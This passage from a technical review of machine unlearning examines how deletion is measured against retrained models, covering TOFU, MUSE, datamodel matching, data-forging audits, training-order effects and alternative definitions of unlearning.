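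The 100 repetitions also drew new samples from the same trained generators, so they measure sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. A useful control would be to train a second GAN on all the data with a new seed and check that the test doesn't classify it as a model retrained without the deleted data.

Kong and Alfeld point out that the test is easier than membership inference because the tester knows the rest of the training set and has only two hypotheses to tell apart. Having only two hypotheses also limits the test's use, because approximate unlearning usually produces a model that is neither the original nor the retrained one, and the test can't show that both hypotheses are false.

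### How many samples are enough?

If a model produces some output with probability q, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. In the T-shirt experiment, 0.74% of the original diffusion model's samples showed the shirt. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0074) ≈ 404 draws

If no shirt appears, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3 divided by the number of draws, at 95% confidence.

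| Draws without a copy | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 404 | 0.74% |
| 30,720 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The third row uses the number of draws in the T-shirt experiment. The first row uses the number of samples per prompt used to compute SISS's success rate on Stable Diffusion. With that many samples, a model that still copied the photograph one time in ten would pass almost a fifth of the time.

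These limits also assume that the tester recognises every copy. If the detector misses half of them, the limits double.

### Forget quality in TOFU

TOFU has 20 questions about each of its 200 fictitious authors. Its forget quality score starts from a truth ratio for each question about the deleted authors:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer)

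Each probability is normalized for answer length, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the correct one gets 0.8, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25. A model that never saw the author in training should usually have a higher ratio.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. For every cut-off, the test computes the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

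A high p-value means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that the models are equal. It also depends heavily on the number of questions. Here is the p-value for the same gap of 0.125 at TOFU's three standard sizes:

| Authors deleted | Questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.004 |

The measure is still in use. *TULIP* (2026) reports it for TOFU and for a set of 20 questions about a sales contract. With 20 questions, the gap has to reach 0.45 before the p-value falls below 0.05.

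Small differences between high scores mean little. With 200 questions, p-values of 0.92 and 0.79 correspond to gaps of 11 and 13 questions. Temper-Then-Tilt's lead over NPO at 5% deletion was about this size. Models that have never seen the data can also score below 1. When *TOFU* (2024) compared models trained on three different retain sets, using questions none of them had trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

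The test also does not account for which ratio belongs to which question, so if an unlearned model retains too much information about one author and too little about another, the two errors can cancel.

A more serious weakness is the choice of reference answer. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to delete 1% of the authors from a Llama model. The logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like progress, yet in their examples the model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases in the truth ratio with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but a test with 40 questions per model can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The last figure must be on some other scale.)

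### Privacy leakage in MUSE

MUSE, a benchmark that Weijia Shi and others published in 2024, tests unlearning on news articles and Harry Potter books. Its privacy-leakage measure uses membership inference. The attack looks at the least likely tokens in a text, since a model that has trained on the text tends to find even those fairly predictable. The result is the probability, called the AUC, that the attack ranks a deleted text and a held-out text in the right order. The measure compares it with the same figure for a retrained model:

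privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.48 and the unlearned model's is 0.60, the leakage is 25%. The comparison with the retrained model is necessary because the deleted and held-out texts may differ in subject or style, so the attack may separate them even in a model trained on neither. The ideal value is zero, and a large positive or negative value indicates incomplete deletion or overshooting. The measure needs only one retrained model, but with only one, its random seed affects every score.

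### Results under stricter tests

Many approximate methods do much worse on stricter tests. On TOFU, none of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested brought FADE close to the baseline between retrained models, and FADE got worse the longer gradient ascent ran. They found the same problem with methods for removing a painter's style from image generators. For Monet, FADE was 0.27 between two retrained models and 84.4 for the original model. After unlearning with ESD, it rose to 180.9, although a classifier no longer recognised Monet's style in any of the images.

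Part of this is because FADE has no upper limit. A model that gives an answer probability e⁻²⁵ will practically never produce it, and neither will one that gives it e⁻¹⁸⁵⁶, but the second adds about 74 times as much to the score. A model can therefore be further from a retrained model on FADE than the original is, without behaving less like the retrained one. The lack of an upper limit is a weaker explanation for the failure to reach the baseline, since the unlearned language models often refused to answer or produced gibberish, while the retrained ones made plausible guesses.

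Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning on poisoned data, training examples that an attacker has altered to change the model's behaviour. They ran eight methods with the full list of altered examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method matched retraining across the attacks, on either an image classifier or a small language model. Most did well on a standard membership test, but a stricter test showed that none had fully removed the altered data.

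The results varied a lot with the type of attack. In one case, poisoning lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% reached by retraining. The same approach usually failed against attacks that target specific images. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success depends on the type of attack and its setting.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean data hardly affect. Their evidence, from linear and logistic regression, fits the earlier two-weight model, in which the retained example didn't affect the second weight and so couldn't undo the deleted example's effect on it.

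### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues attribute much of the failure to missing targets. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a deleted example but has no target value at which to stop. They first tested the case where the target is known by fine-tuning the original model to match a retrained model's outputs on the deleted images and a sample of the retained ones. As measured by KLoM, the result was close to that of full retraining and took less than 5% of the compute. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the deleted images.

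In practice the provider doesn't have those outputs, so their method, datamodel matching, predicts them. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate how much each training example i adds to the output on an input x. Call this effect βᵢ(x). The predicted output after a deletion is

original output on x − sum of βᵢ(x) over the deleted examples

If the original output is 6 and the two deleted examples contributed 1.5 and 0.5, the target is 4. The provider then fine-tunes the model toward targets computed this way. On KLoM, the method did nearly as well as fine-tuning toward real outputs from retrained models, while earlier methods often did worse than the unchanged model. The method was least accurate on some of the retained images.

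The estimates used between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. The provider trains these models only once and can reuse them for many requests, but a provider who expects just a few hundred requests would use less computation by retraining each time. TRAK, a faster way to estimate the effects, needs a thousandth of the compute and still works, though less well.

Neither the method nor the measure has become standard. A 2026 paper by Mirlach and colleagues discusses datamodel matching, but its main comparison evaluates nine other methods by accuracy and membership inference.

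### Held-out data as a stand-in

Mirlach and colleagues' own method, ReGUn, uses data that the original model was not trained on as the reference, in place of a retrained model. For each batch of deleted images, it picks held-out images with the same mix of classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the model to give this average prediction on every deleted image in the batch, while continuing ordinary training on retained images.

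The reasoning is sound for random deletions, because the deleted images are new to a retrained model, just as test images are. When Mirlach and colleagues removed a random 10% of Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model correctly classified 59.5% of the deleted images and 59.3% of the test images.

The next table shows the difference from retraining in percentage points, averaged over the three accuracies and the membership score. The CIFAR-10 model is a ResNet-18, and the Tiny-ImageNet model is a Swin-T transformer.

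| Dataset | Deleted | Original model | Best of nine other methods | ReGUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 3.88 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 3.88 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 4.79 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 19.21 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 19.58 | 5.93 | 3.05 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 23.58 | 3.32 | 1.37 |

Measured by the average, ReGUn was closest to retraining in four of the six cases, but the average obscures a large loss of test accuracy. With 10% of Tiny-ImageNet deleted, ReGUn's test accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 59.3% for the retrained model.

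The training target also differs from what a retrained model would predict for a particular image. If a batch has equal numbers of cats and dogs, the averaged prediction is roughly 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". ReGUn pushes the prediction for even an obvious cat toward that average, although a retrained model might give "cat" a probability of 95%. Ordinary training on the retained images presumably keeps the prediction from reaching the average. Choosing the held-out images without regard to class worked almost as well, which also suggests that the target is only a rough guide.

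Mirlach and colleagues found no consistent advantage in making the held-out predictions with a retrained model instead of the original, even though the original's predictions may still be influenced by the deleted data. The two models disagreed noticeably on single images, but only 3% to 11% of that disagreement remained after averaging over a batch.

This fails when the provider deletes a whole class. If all the cats are deleted, the original model still labels held-out cats as cats, which a retrained model could not do. Here the retrained model did provide a better reference. The same problem should arise whenever the deleted examples are unusual, such as one patient's X-rays or a set of mislabelled photographs, because ordinary held-out data don't show what a retrained model would predict for them.

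The held-out set can be small. On CIFAR-10, results hardly changed when Mirlach and colleagues cut it from 4,500 images by several orders of magnitude. But it has to come from the same source as the training data, and the provider must be sure the model never trained on it. The evaluation still needed retrained models, even with held-out data. The membership test used four models trained on the retain set, and every gap in the table is a distance from a retrained model.

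## Cases where the retrained model is not a single target

Measuring the distance to a retrained model makes sense only if we specify which model, or which distribution of models, counts as retrained. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights are not enough to determine whether an example was in its training data, so unlearning cannot be defined by the weights it produces. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models train on the same data in different orders, common unlearning methods cannot bring them all to the same retrained model.

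### The same weights from different data

A training step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues consider an auditor who has a log of every batch and of the weights after every step. The auditor recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is within a small tolerance of the logged weights. If a dataset without the deleted example could also have produced every step within that tolerance, the same final weights count as a result of training with or without the example. A provider whose only goal is to match the weights of some retrained model could then leave the original model unchanged.

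Their proof that such datasets exist relies on large batches. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average gradient of b random examples is within a distance t of the population average with probability at least

1 − σ² / (b · t²)

where σ² is the variance of one example's gradient, added up over all the weights. With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, this guarantees nothing for 100 examples but gives 99% for 10,000. As batches grow, two datasets from the same population become ever more likely to reproduce each other's training steps within any fixed tolerance. The proof does not cover every model, though. In Guo and colleagues' regression, where each example has an input coordinate to itself, a non-zero weight proves that the example was there.

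Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. A provider can claim to have run a particular procedure, and must design that procedure so outsiders can audit it.

The (ε, δ) definition already compares algorithms, because it concerns how often each outcome occurs. A single six doesn't tell us whether a die is fair or loaded, but the two dice can still show sixes at different rates. Similarly, training may be able to produce the same weights with or without an example, but be much more likely to produce them with it. Leaving the model unchanged is exact unlearning only if the original and retrained weights have the same distribution. The argument does work against Cao and Yang's more lenient rule, which accepts any model that retraining might have produced.

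Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They point out that one could also make the distributions match by changing how often training picks each batch from the smaller dataset. But this changes the training algorithm, and unlearning is defined by comparison with retraining under the original algorithm. So the definition has to specify how training selects batches, which is close to what they recommend. They also accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, as long as somebody checks that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

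The objection still holds only for verifying that the data was removed. A patient who receives one model cannot examine the distribution of models that retraining could produce, so some later systems, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), try to prove that the provider carried out the right computation.

(Retraining correctly may not even be enough for privacy. *Forget Unlearning* shows that a retrained model can reveal a deleted record if people decide what to delete by looking at published models. Suppose ten patients ask for deletion only if the published model suggests that Ann's record was in the data. If the retrained model then lacks those ten patients, their absence is evidence about Ann, even though her record is gone too.)

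### How closely can other data reproduce a training step?

Thudi and colleagues' proof works for any tolerance above zero, but an auditor's tolerance can be very small. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) considers exact reproduction and gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. These conditions are quick to check during training, and they held at every point sampled.

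Requiring an exact match can be unfair to an honest provider, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error for a small digit classifier with all sources of randomness switched off. Recomputing a training step on the same type of graphics processor gave no error, while on another type the weights differed by about 10⁻⁶.

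They then compared such harmless errors with those from published methods of substituting data. When the whole batch was different, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest harmless error at standard precision, and at least 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise number format. Larger batches would reduce the errors only slowly, because the typical distance between two random batches' averages falls with the square root of the batch size. Reducing that distance by a factor of 10,000 would take batches 100 million times as large.

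The results were less clear when only one example in a batch was different. The error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the harmless level, and in bfloat16 it was sometimes no larger than that level. It was smallest when the model already had a low loss on the example, so the example hardly affected that step. But an example normally appears once per epoch, including early in training when its loss is still high, so a false log would have to pass at those steps too.

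Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. For linear regression and one-layer networks, they prove that the set of data points whose gradient is within ε of a given one has a volume on the order of ε, and far less when ε is very small. Under their more general conditions, the volume shrinks like

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of input dimensions and r is a number below d that depends on the model. If d − r is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A random example is therefore extremely unlikely to be a good substitute. This doesn't stop somebody from constructing one, but Dixit and colleagues expect constructed data to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

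These results make the ambiguity much smaller in practice than in Thudi and colleagues' limit of very large batches, but they don't rule out better methods of substitution. Suliman and colleagues show that there may be infinitely many exact substitutes if inputs can be any real numbers. They only conjecture that it is infeasible to find one that is also a valid image, with pixel values in the allowed range.

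### The same stages in a different order

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example first to follow instructions, then to refuse dangerous requests, then to do mathematics. Yu and colleagues study how the same unlearning method affects two models that went through the same stages in different orders. They restrict themselves to "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

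Their theorem concerns linear regression, and a model with a single weight illustrates it. The weight starts at 0. Each stage trains on one example with input 1 and minimises the squared error plus the squared change in the weight, so the weight ends up halfway between its previous value and the label. Stage A has label 4 and stage B has label 8. Training on A and then B takes the weight from 0 to 2 to 5. Training on B and then A takes it from 0 to 4, and stage A leaves it at 4.

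Now the provider has to delete stage B. Retraining on A alone gives a weight of 2, whichever order the provider originally trained in. Gradient ascent on B's example with a step size of 0.05 increases the weight's distance from 8 by 10% per step.

| Ascent steps | A then B | B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 1.95 |
| 20 | −12.18 | −18.91 | 6.73 |

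One model passes close to the retrained weight of 2 after four steps and the other after seven, so no fixed number of steps works for both.

With many weights, write Δ₀ for the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δₜ for the difference after t steps. Then

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ · Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and X contains the k forget-set inputs. The labels drop out because both models have the same ones. Differences in directions that the forget set doesn't involve stay as they are. In the other directions, each step multiplies the difference by 1 + λ, where λ is a positive eigenvalue of M, so the gap grows exponentially, like compound interest. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data from continuous distributions, the initial gap almost certainly has a part that grows. The two models' predictions on a large enough test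 set must then drift apart too, and eventually at least one of the models is outside any chosen distance from a shared retrained model.

### Experiments on Llama and Qwen

Yu and colleagues tested this on five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one in four stages:

- instruction following, with 4,000 examples
- TOFU's fictitious authors, with 4,000 questions
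- mathematics, with 8,000 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems
- safety, with 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

The safety stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages always came in this order. Yu and colleagues then unlearned the refusals for one epoch with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) or its simplified form, SimNPO. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings.

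For the 1B Llama model under gradient ascent, the score was 7.893 with safety first, 5.341 with it second, 6.346 with it third and 0.178 with it last. The refusals became about 2,700 times less likely at a score of 7.893, and 16% less likely at 0.178. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest results across the four orders for gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, in that order. The last column refers to the change in GSM8K accuracy during unlearning, in percentage points.

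| Model | Spread in forget score | Spread in GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.7 / 1.9 / 1.2 | 47 / 59 / 26 |
| Llama 8B | 11.9 / 2.8 / 1.1 | 12 / 21 / 6 |
| Llama 13B | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 24 / 24 / 26 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 9.5 / 3.4 / 2.8 | 57 / 83 / 31 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6 / 3.2 / 1.7 | 28 / 27 / 44 |

The effect on GSM8K differed by over 20 points in 13 of the 15 cases. Accuracy rose for Llama 13B in every order, by 12 to 36 points under gradient ascent, although Yu and colleagues describe the effect as varying degradation.

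Much of the variation in forgetting comes from the training order in which models learned the refusals last. Models usually forgot the refusals most slowly in this order, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. (They count one exception, but their results show two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models.) A possible reason is that a freshly trained model gives its answer a very high probability, which makes the gradient small. The gradient on an answer's score is one minus its probability, so it is 100 times smaller at 99.9% than at 90%.

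That can't be the whole explanation, because some Llama models with almost identical predictions at the start also diverged. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose two models both return 2, one by multiplying an internal feature of 1 by an output weight of 2, and the other by multiplying a feature of 2 by a weight of 1. A training step changes the output weight in proportion to the feature, so the same small step might lower the first model's output to 1.9 and the second's to 1.6.

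The scores have two weaknesses as evidence about retraining. First, they measure how much each model changed, not where it ended up. Models that start in different places have to change by different amounts to reach the same target, so forget scores would vary even if unlearning worked perfectly. Second, although Yu and colleagues also plot the log-probabilities themselves, which do move apart, they never trained a model without the safety stage, so nobody knows how far any of the 60 unlearned models was from such a model.

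The other weakness is that they repeated the experiment with different random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B. Across the four seeds, the results for each order were close together in the first few steps and then spread out. Unlearning therefore amplifies the effect of the seed as well as that of the order, and the single runs on the other models mix the two effects.

### What if each model has its own target?

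If the training algorithm includes the order of the stages, retraining should repeat that order, so two orders of the retained stages can give two different targets. Yu and colleagues' conclusion assumes that all orders share one retrained model, which is not true in general.

This can turn the apparent failure into a success. Suppose we add a third stage, C, with label 12, to the one-weight example and train on it last. The order A, B, C gives a weight of 8.5, and the order B, A, C gives 8. If the provider deletes C, retraining without it in the original order gives targets of 5 for the first model and 4 for the second. Seven steps of gradient ascent on C's example bring the weights to 5.18 and 4.21. The gap between the models has grown from 0.5 to 0.97, close to the gap of 1 needed for both to match their targets.

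Even if the two models have separate targets, the method eventually fails. The distance between the targets is fixed and the gap between the models keeps growing, so at some point the models cannot both be near their own targets. But the theorem then applies only to steps after that point, and a provider might stop before reaching it.

In the main language-model experiment, only the safety stage changes position, so removing it always leaves the instruction, author and mathematics stages in that order. All four orders therefore have the same target, apart from random variation, and Yu and colleagues' assumption holds.

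In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained on the three kinds of answer in separate stages, using all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the two compliant wordings. The other wording also became unlikely only in the two orders where the model had learned the wording to be unlearned first.

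Removing the deleted wording from the six orders leaves two distinct orders, one with the refusal before the remaining wording and one with it after. Each corresponds to three models, of which one lost both wordings and two lost only one, so the outcome depended on the order even among models with the same target. The remaining wording was in the retain set, so a retrained model would probably still produce it. The models that lost only one wording are therefore likely to be closer to the target. Yu and colleagues regard that result as superficial, which it is if the goal is to remove dangerous behaviour.

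The remaining limit applies to methods that use neither the retained data nor the training history. According to Yu and colleagues, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: closeness to retraining, independence from the training order, and use of forget-set gradients alone. They exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or come with certificates, so the result doesn't apply to SISA, SISS or Newton steps that use the retain set. A company that trained its own model also knows the order of the training stages, but someone who downloads a model often doesn't.

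### How much of the divergence comes from gradient ascent?

The exponential growth in the theorem comes from gradient ascent, and the training order only supplies the initial difference. The formula for Δₜ would be the same if different random seeds had caused that difference. In the example with stages A and B, even a model that started at the retrained weight of 2 would be at −32 after 20 steps. Gradient descent on A's example with the same step size would shrink the gap between two models by 10% per step, although both would approach 4 rather than 2. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) uses this contraction to certify unlearning for strongly convex losses, but for non-convex losses its bounds allow the gap to grow under descent too.

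NPO helps separate the two effects in the language models because its updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely than it was originally. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO reduced the spread in forget scores by 65% to 77% for Llama 1B, Llama 8B and Qwen 1.5B. Unbounded ascent therefore seems to account for most of the spread in those models. It doesn't account for the differences on GSM8K, which were larger with NPO than with gradient ascent in the same three models. For Llama 13B, where the refusals changed little, the two methods gave almost the same results. This is expected because NPO's first update is identical to gradient ascent, and it shows that the order can matter early in ascent.

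Ascent can also fail when there is only one training order. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyses a classifier trained to lower the average loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a feature that always points to the right label appears in 10% of the retained examples and 9% of the deleted ones, and the deleted examples make up a tenth of the data. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and the exponential loss used in the paper, the feature's weight is 0.564 in the original model and 0.567 in the retrained one, but the combined objective has its minimum at 0.091. The first step already moves the weight away from its retrained value, so neither stopping early nor using retained data helps.

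Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich studied whether a model can reach its own target by ascent, again with a single training order. In their construction, a simple shortcut predicts the label throughout the data. A second pattern, whether two numbers have the same sign, predicts the label in the retained data and the opposite label in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the pattern has a strength of 0.01 in the retained data and 0.99 in the forget set, so the two contributions cancel. The original model learns only the shortcut, while a retrained model learns the pattern, and over time the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison.

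Gradient ascent on the forget set eventually gives the shortcut and the pattern the same relative strength they have in the retrained model. But if the shortcut is strong enough, or the initial weights are small enough, this takes nearly as long as retraining.

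## Cases where matching the retrained model is not the goal

Even when the retrained model is well defined, matching it exactly may not remove the information someone wanted deleted. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete her chest X-ray, and the provider removes that file from the training data. The retain set may still contain a duplicate from another department, a second scan from the following week, and a letter in which her doctor describes the finding. A model retrained on this data could still reproduce the image or the diagnosis.

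Sometimes information survives deletion even though no single retained example contains it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting where researchers and data protection regulators discussed such "latent" information. Suppose one text mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and another that John's house is in Washington. A model can infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, so deleting a third text that says so directly would achieve little.

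### The error that retraining leaves

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, measured how well retrained models still predict deleted examples. Their models predict properties of crystals, which often have close relatives in the data because swapping one element for a similar one can leave the crystal lattice intact. They call the retrained model's expected error on a deleted example the "deletion floor". (The name is a little misleading, since an unlearned model can have a smaller error than this.)

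They began with artificial data containing 90 families of very similar points and 160 isolated points. For each family size, they generated 300 random datasets, deleted one family member from each, and refitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The median squared error on the deleted point, as a fraction of the original model's test error, was 0.326 when the point had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained, and 0.020 when 15 remained. The first relative therefore accounted for most of the drop. Larger families also meant more training data, which may explain part of the drop, but errors on deleted isolated points stayed higher throughout, which suggests that the relatives themselves helped.

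A simple bound shows how a retained neighbour keeps the error low:

error on deleted example ≤ error on neighbour + L · distance + difference in labels

L limits how fast the retrained model's predictions can change between inputs. If the model fits the neighbour to within 0.02, L is 0.5, the inputs are 0.1 apart, and the labels differ by 0.03, then the error on the deleted example is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.10.

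Polat and colleagues then used 44,344 crystal structures from the Materials Project, a public database, to predict formation energy per atom. They estimated the bound for each deletion from the original model and checked whether the estimate predicted the error after retraining. In the more flexible of two models, deletions with high estimates had almost five times the median error of those with low estimates. But the rank correlation between estimate and error was only 0.26, so the nearest neighbour explains only part of the error.

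A deleted record can have had considerable influence on a model even if the error on that record is low after retraining. On the same 200 deletions, the more flexible model had a median squared error of 0.0118 after retraining, compared with 0.0324 for the simpler one. But deleting a record changed its prediction by a median of 0.0152 electronvolts per atom in the flexible model, compared with 0.0050 in the simpler one. The reason is leverage, which also appeared in the projective residual update. Apart from a small adjustment to the penalty, deletion divides a point's original error by one minus its leverage. For example, deletion raises one model's error from 0.20 to 0.204 if the leverage is 0.02, and another's from 0.10 to 0.118 if the leverage is 0.15, so the second model's error grows more but remains lower.

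The next table shows median results over the 200 deletions for several approximate methods on the simpler model. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the deleted example with ordinary training on the retained ones.

| Method | Error on deleted example, relative to retrained model | Test error, compared with original model |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 7% lower | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 7% lower | unchanged |
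| Damped Newton step | 7% lower | unchanged |
| SCRUB, adapted to regression | 14% higher | 0.1% higher |
| NegGrad+ | 65% higher | 1.3% higher |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1 times as high | 8.3% higher |

Fine-tuning and the damped Newton step look good here, but so does leaving the model unchanged. (Without damping, the Newton step would have been exact.) Gradient ascent would score best on any measure that rewards errors on deleted examples, although its error on them is three times the retrained model's and it makes the other predictions worse.

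Polat and colleagues also prove that a large error on the deleted example can be incompatible with a close match to retraining. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the retrained model's expected error is 0.1, an unlearned model with an expected error of 0.5 requires an ε of at least ln 5, or about 1.6, when δ is zero. In the experiment, "retraining" refitted only the weights. The scaling of the inputs still came from the full data, including the deleted record, though one record among 35,476 training examples probably changes the scaling very little.

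### Removing examples or removing a concept

For people who want the whole subject gone, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference model. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the given examples, and "unlearning" for removing the entire concept or behaviour that those examples represent. If C is the set of all training examples of the concept, including the forget set F, the two reference models are

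untraining: A(D without F)

unlearning: A(D without C)

They illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it was trained on many others, but it gets the star wrong because stars are rare in the data. After unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

Both definitions rely on retraining, and they coincide when F already contains every example of the concept. However, it may be impossible to specify C. Three photographs of black cats could stand for black cats, all cats or all pets, and each reading gives a different retrained model. Even if the concept is agreed, a provider would have to find every instance of it in the training data. For a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no sensible set of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues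 exclude such abilities from their definition.

The distinction matters in practice when a provider discovers only some of the corrupted examples in its data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues in which methods designed for untraining failed badly here. Perfect retraining on the retain set would not have solved the problem either, because that set still contains the undiscovered examples. Membership tests can mislead for a similar reason, since a model may show no trace of the forget set but still retain the concept from other examples.

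Li and colleagues found that a model edited with negative preference optimization gave paraphrased answers. Triantafillou and colleagues also ask whether this was a failure, since untraining might only require suppressing one wording. But the edited model's answers stayed closer to the original answers than a retrained model's did, so it missed the untraining target too.

### Choosing what to delete

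Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, avoid the need for a complete list of examples. They start from samples of an unwanted distribution p₁ and a wanted distribution p₂. The aim is to delete as few examples as possible so that the distribution p of the remaining data satisfies

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The provider then retrains on the edited data. A large α keeps the model away from the unwanted material, and a small ε protects the rest.

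For Gaussians with the same spread, the smallest possible ε for a given α is (√α − √K)², where K is the divergence KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) and α is at least K. If K is 2, keeping only the wanted distribution gives α = 2 with ε = 0, while reaching α = 4.5 requires an ε of at least 0.5. The definition therefore allows a provider to push the data further from the unwanted distribution than removing all of the unwanted data would, which no definition based on retraining without C would require.

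The selection rule deletes the unwanted examples that look least like the wanted data, since these pull the fitted distribution furthest away from it. When the wanted and unwanted distributions are close, the simplified bounds suggest that if random deletion could leave a quarter of the unwanted examples in place, selective deletion could leave half. The table shows the share of unwanted examples that had to be deleted to halve the retrained model's performance on them.

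| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Cat photographs in CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% |

The 2026 conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, reports a saving of 15% to 82% compared with deleting all the unwanted data.

Halving performance is a modest goal, however. The classifier still recognises cats about half as often as before, while one trained without any cat photographs would not learn to answer "cat" at all. The method also does nothing for someone whose photograph is among those kept. It seems better suited to weakening the influence of a large body of text or images than to handling individual deletion requests.

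### Who should get the word "unlearning"?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to use the word in almost the opposite way from Triantafillou and colleagues. They would keep "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, namely making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Other interventions would get their own names:

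- suppression, which lowers the probability of chosen outputs
- editing, which replaces one answer or fact with another
- refusal, which trains the model to decline certain questions

They also separate out methods that scramble a model's internal representations and filters that act only when the model is in use.

Their best argument for the narrow meaning concerns a reasoning skill. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions that another company's model generated. The model gets better at mathematics in general, and the other company demands that the solutions be removed. If the model now refuses to answer the questions in that dataset, it passes any test that counts failed answers as forgetting. But it still solves new problems better than it would have without the solutions. The retraining standard requires the model to lose any skill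 it gained from the solutions, unless it would have learned the same skill from the retained textbooks. The right test therefore compares the model's performance on new problems with that of a retrained model.

Retraining a frontier model to make this comparison is often infeasible, but Yoon and colleagues argue that a goal keeps its meaning even when it is hard to reach or check. Researchers who can't retrain should compare with the best available substitute and explain its limits. The substitute could be a checkpoint from before the disputed data was added, a repeat of only the fine-tuning stage, or a smaller-scale retraining study. Without such a comparison, they should claim suppression or refusal rather than unlearning.

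This seems right as a rule about claims, since a refusal isn't a deletion, however expensive retraining is. The rule helps less with measurement. A small model may never learn the reasoning skill from the disputed solutions, and a small-scale study would then miss the effect being studied. An earlier checkpoint also lacks everything the model later learned from permitted data.

The proposed boundary between unlearning and filtering is also not always clear. Yoon and colleagues allow closeness to retraining to be measured on outputs, but they class any method that leaves the weights unchanged as a filter rather than unlearning. Kong and Alfeld's rejection sampling fits both descriptions, because it leaves the weights unchanged but aims to match the retrained model's output distribution.

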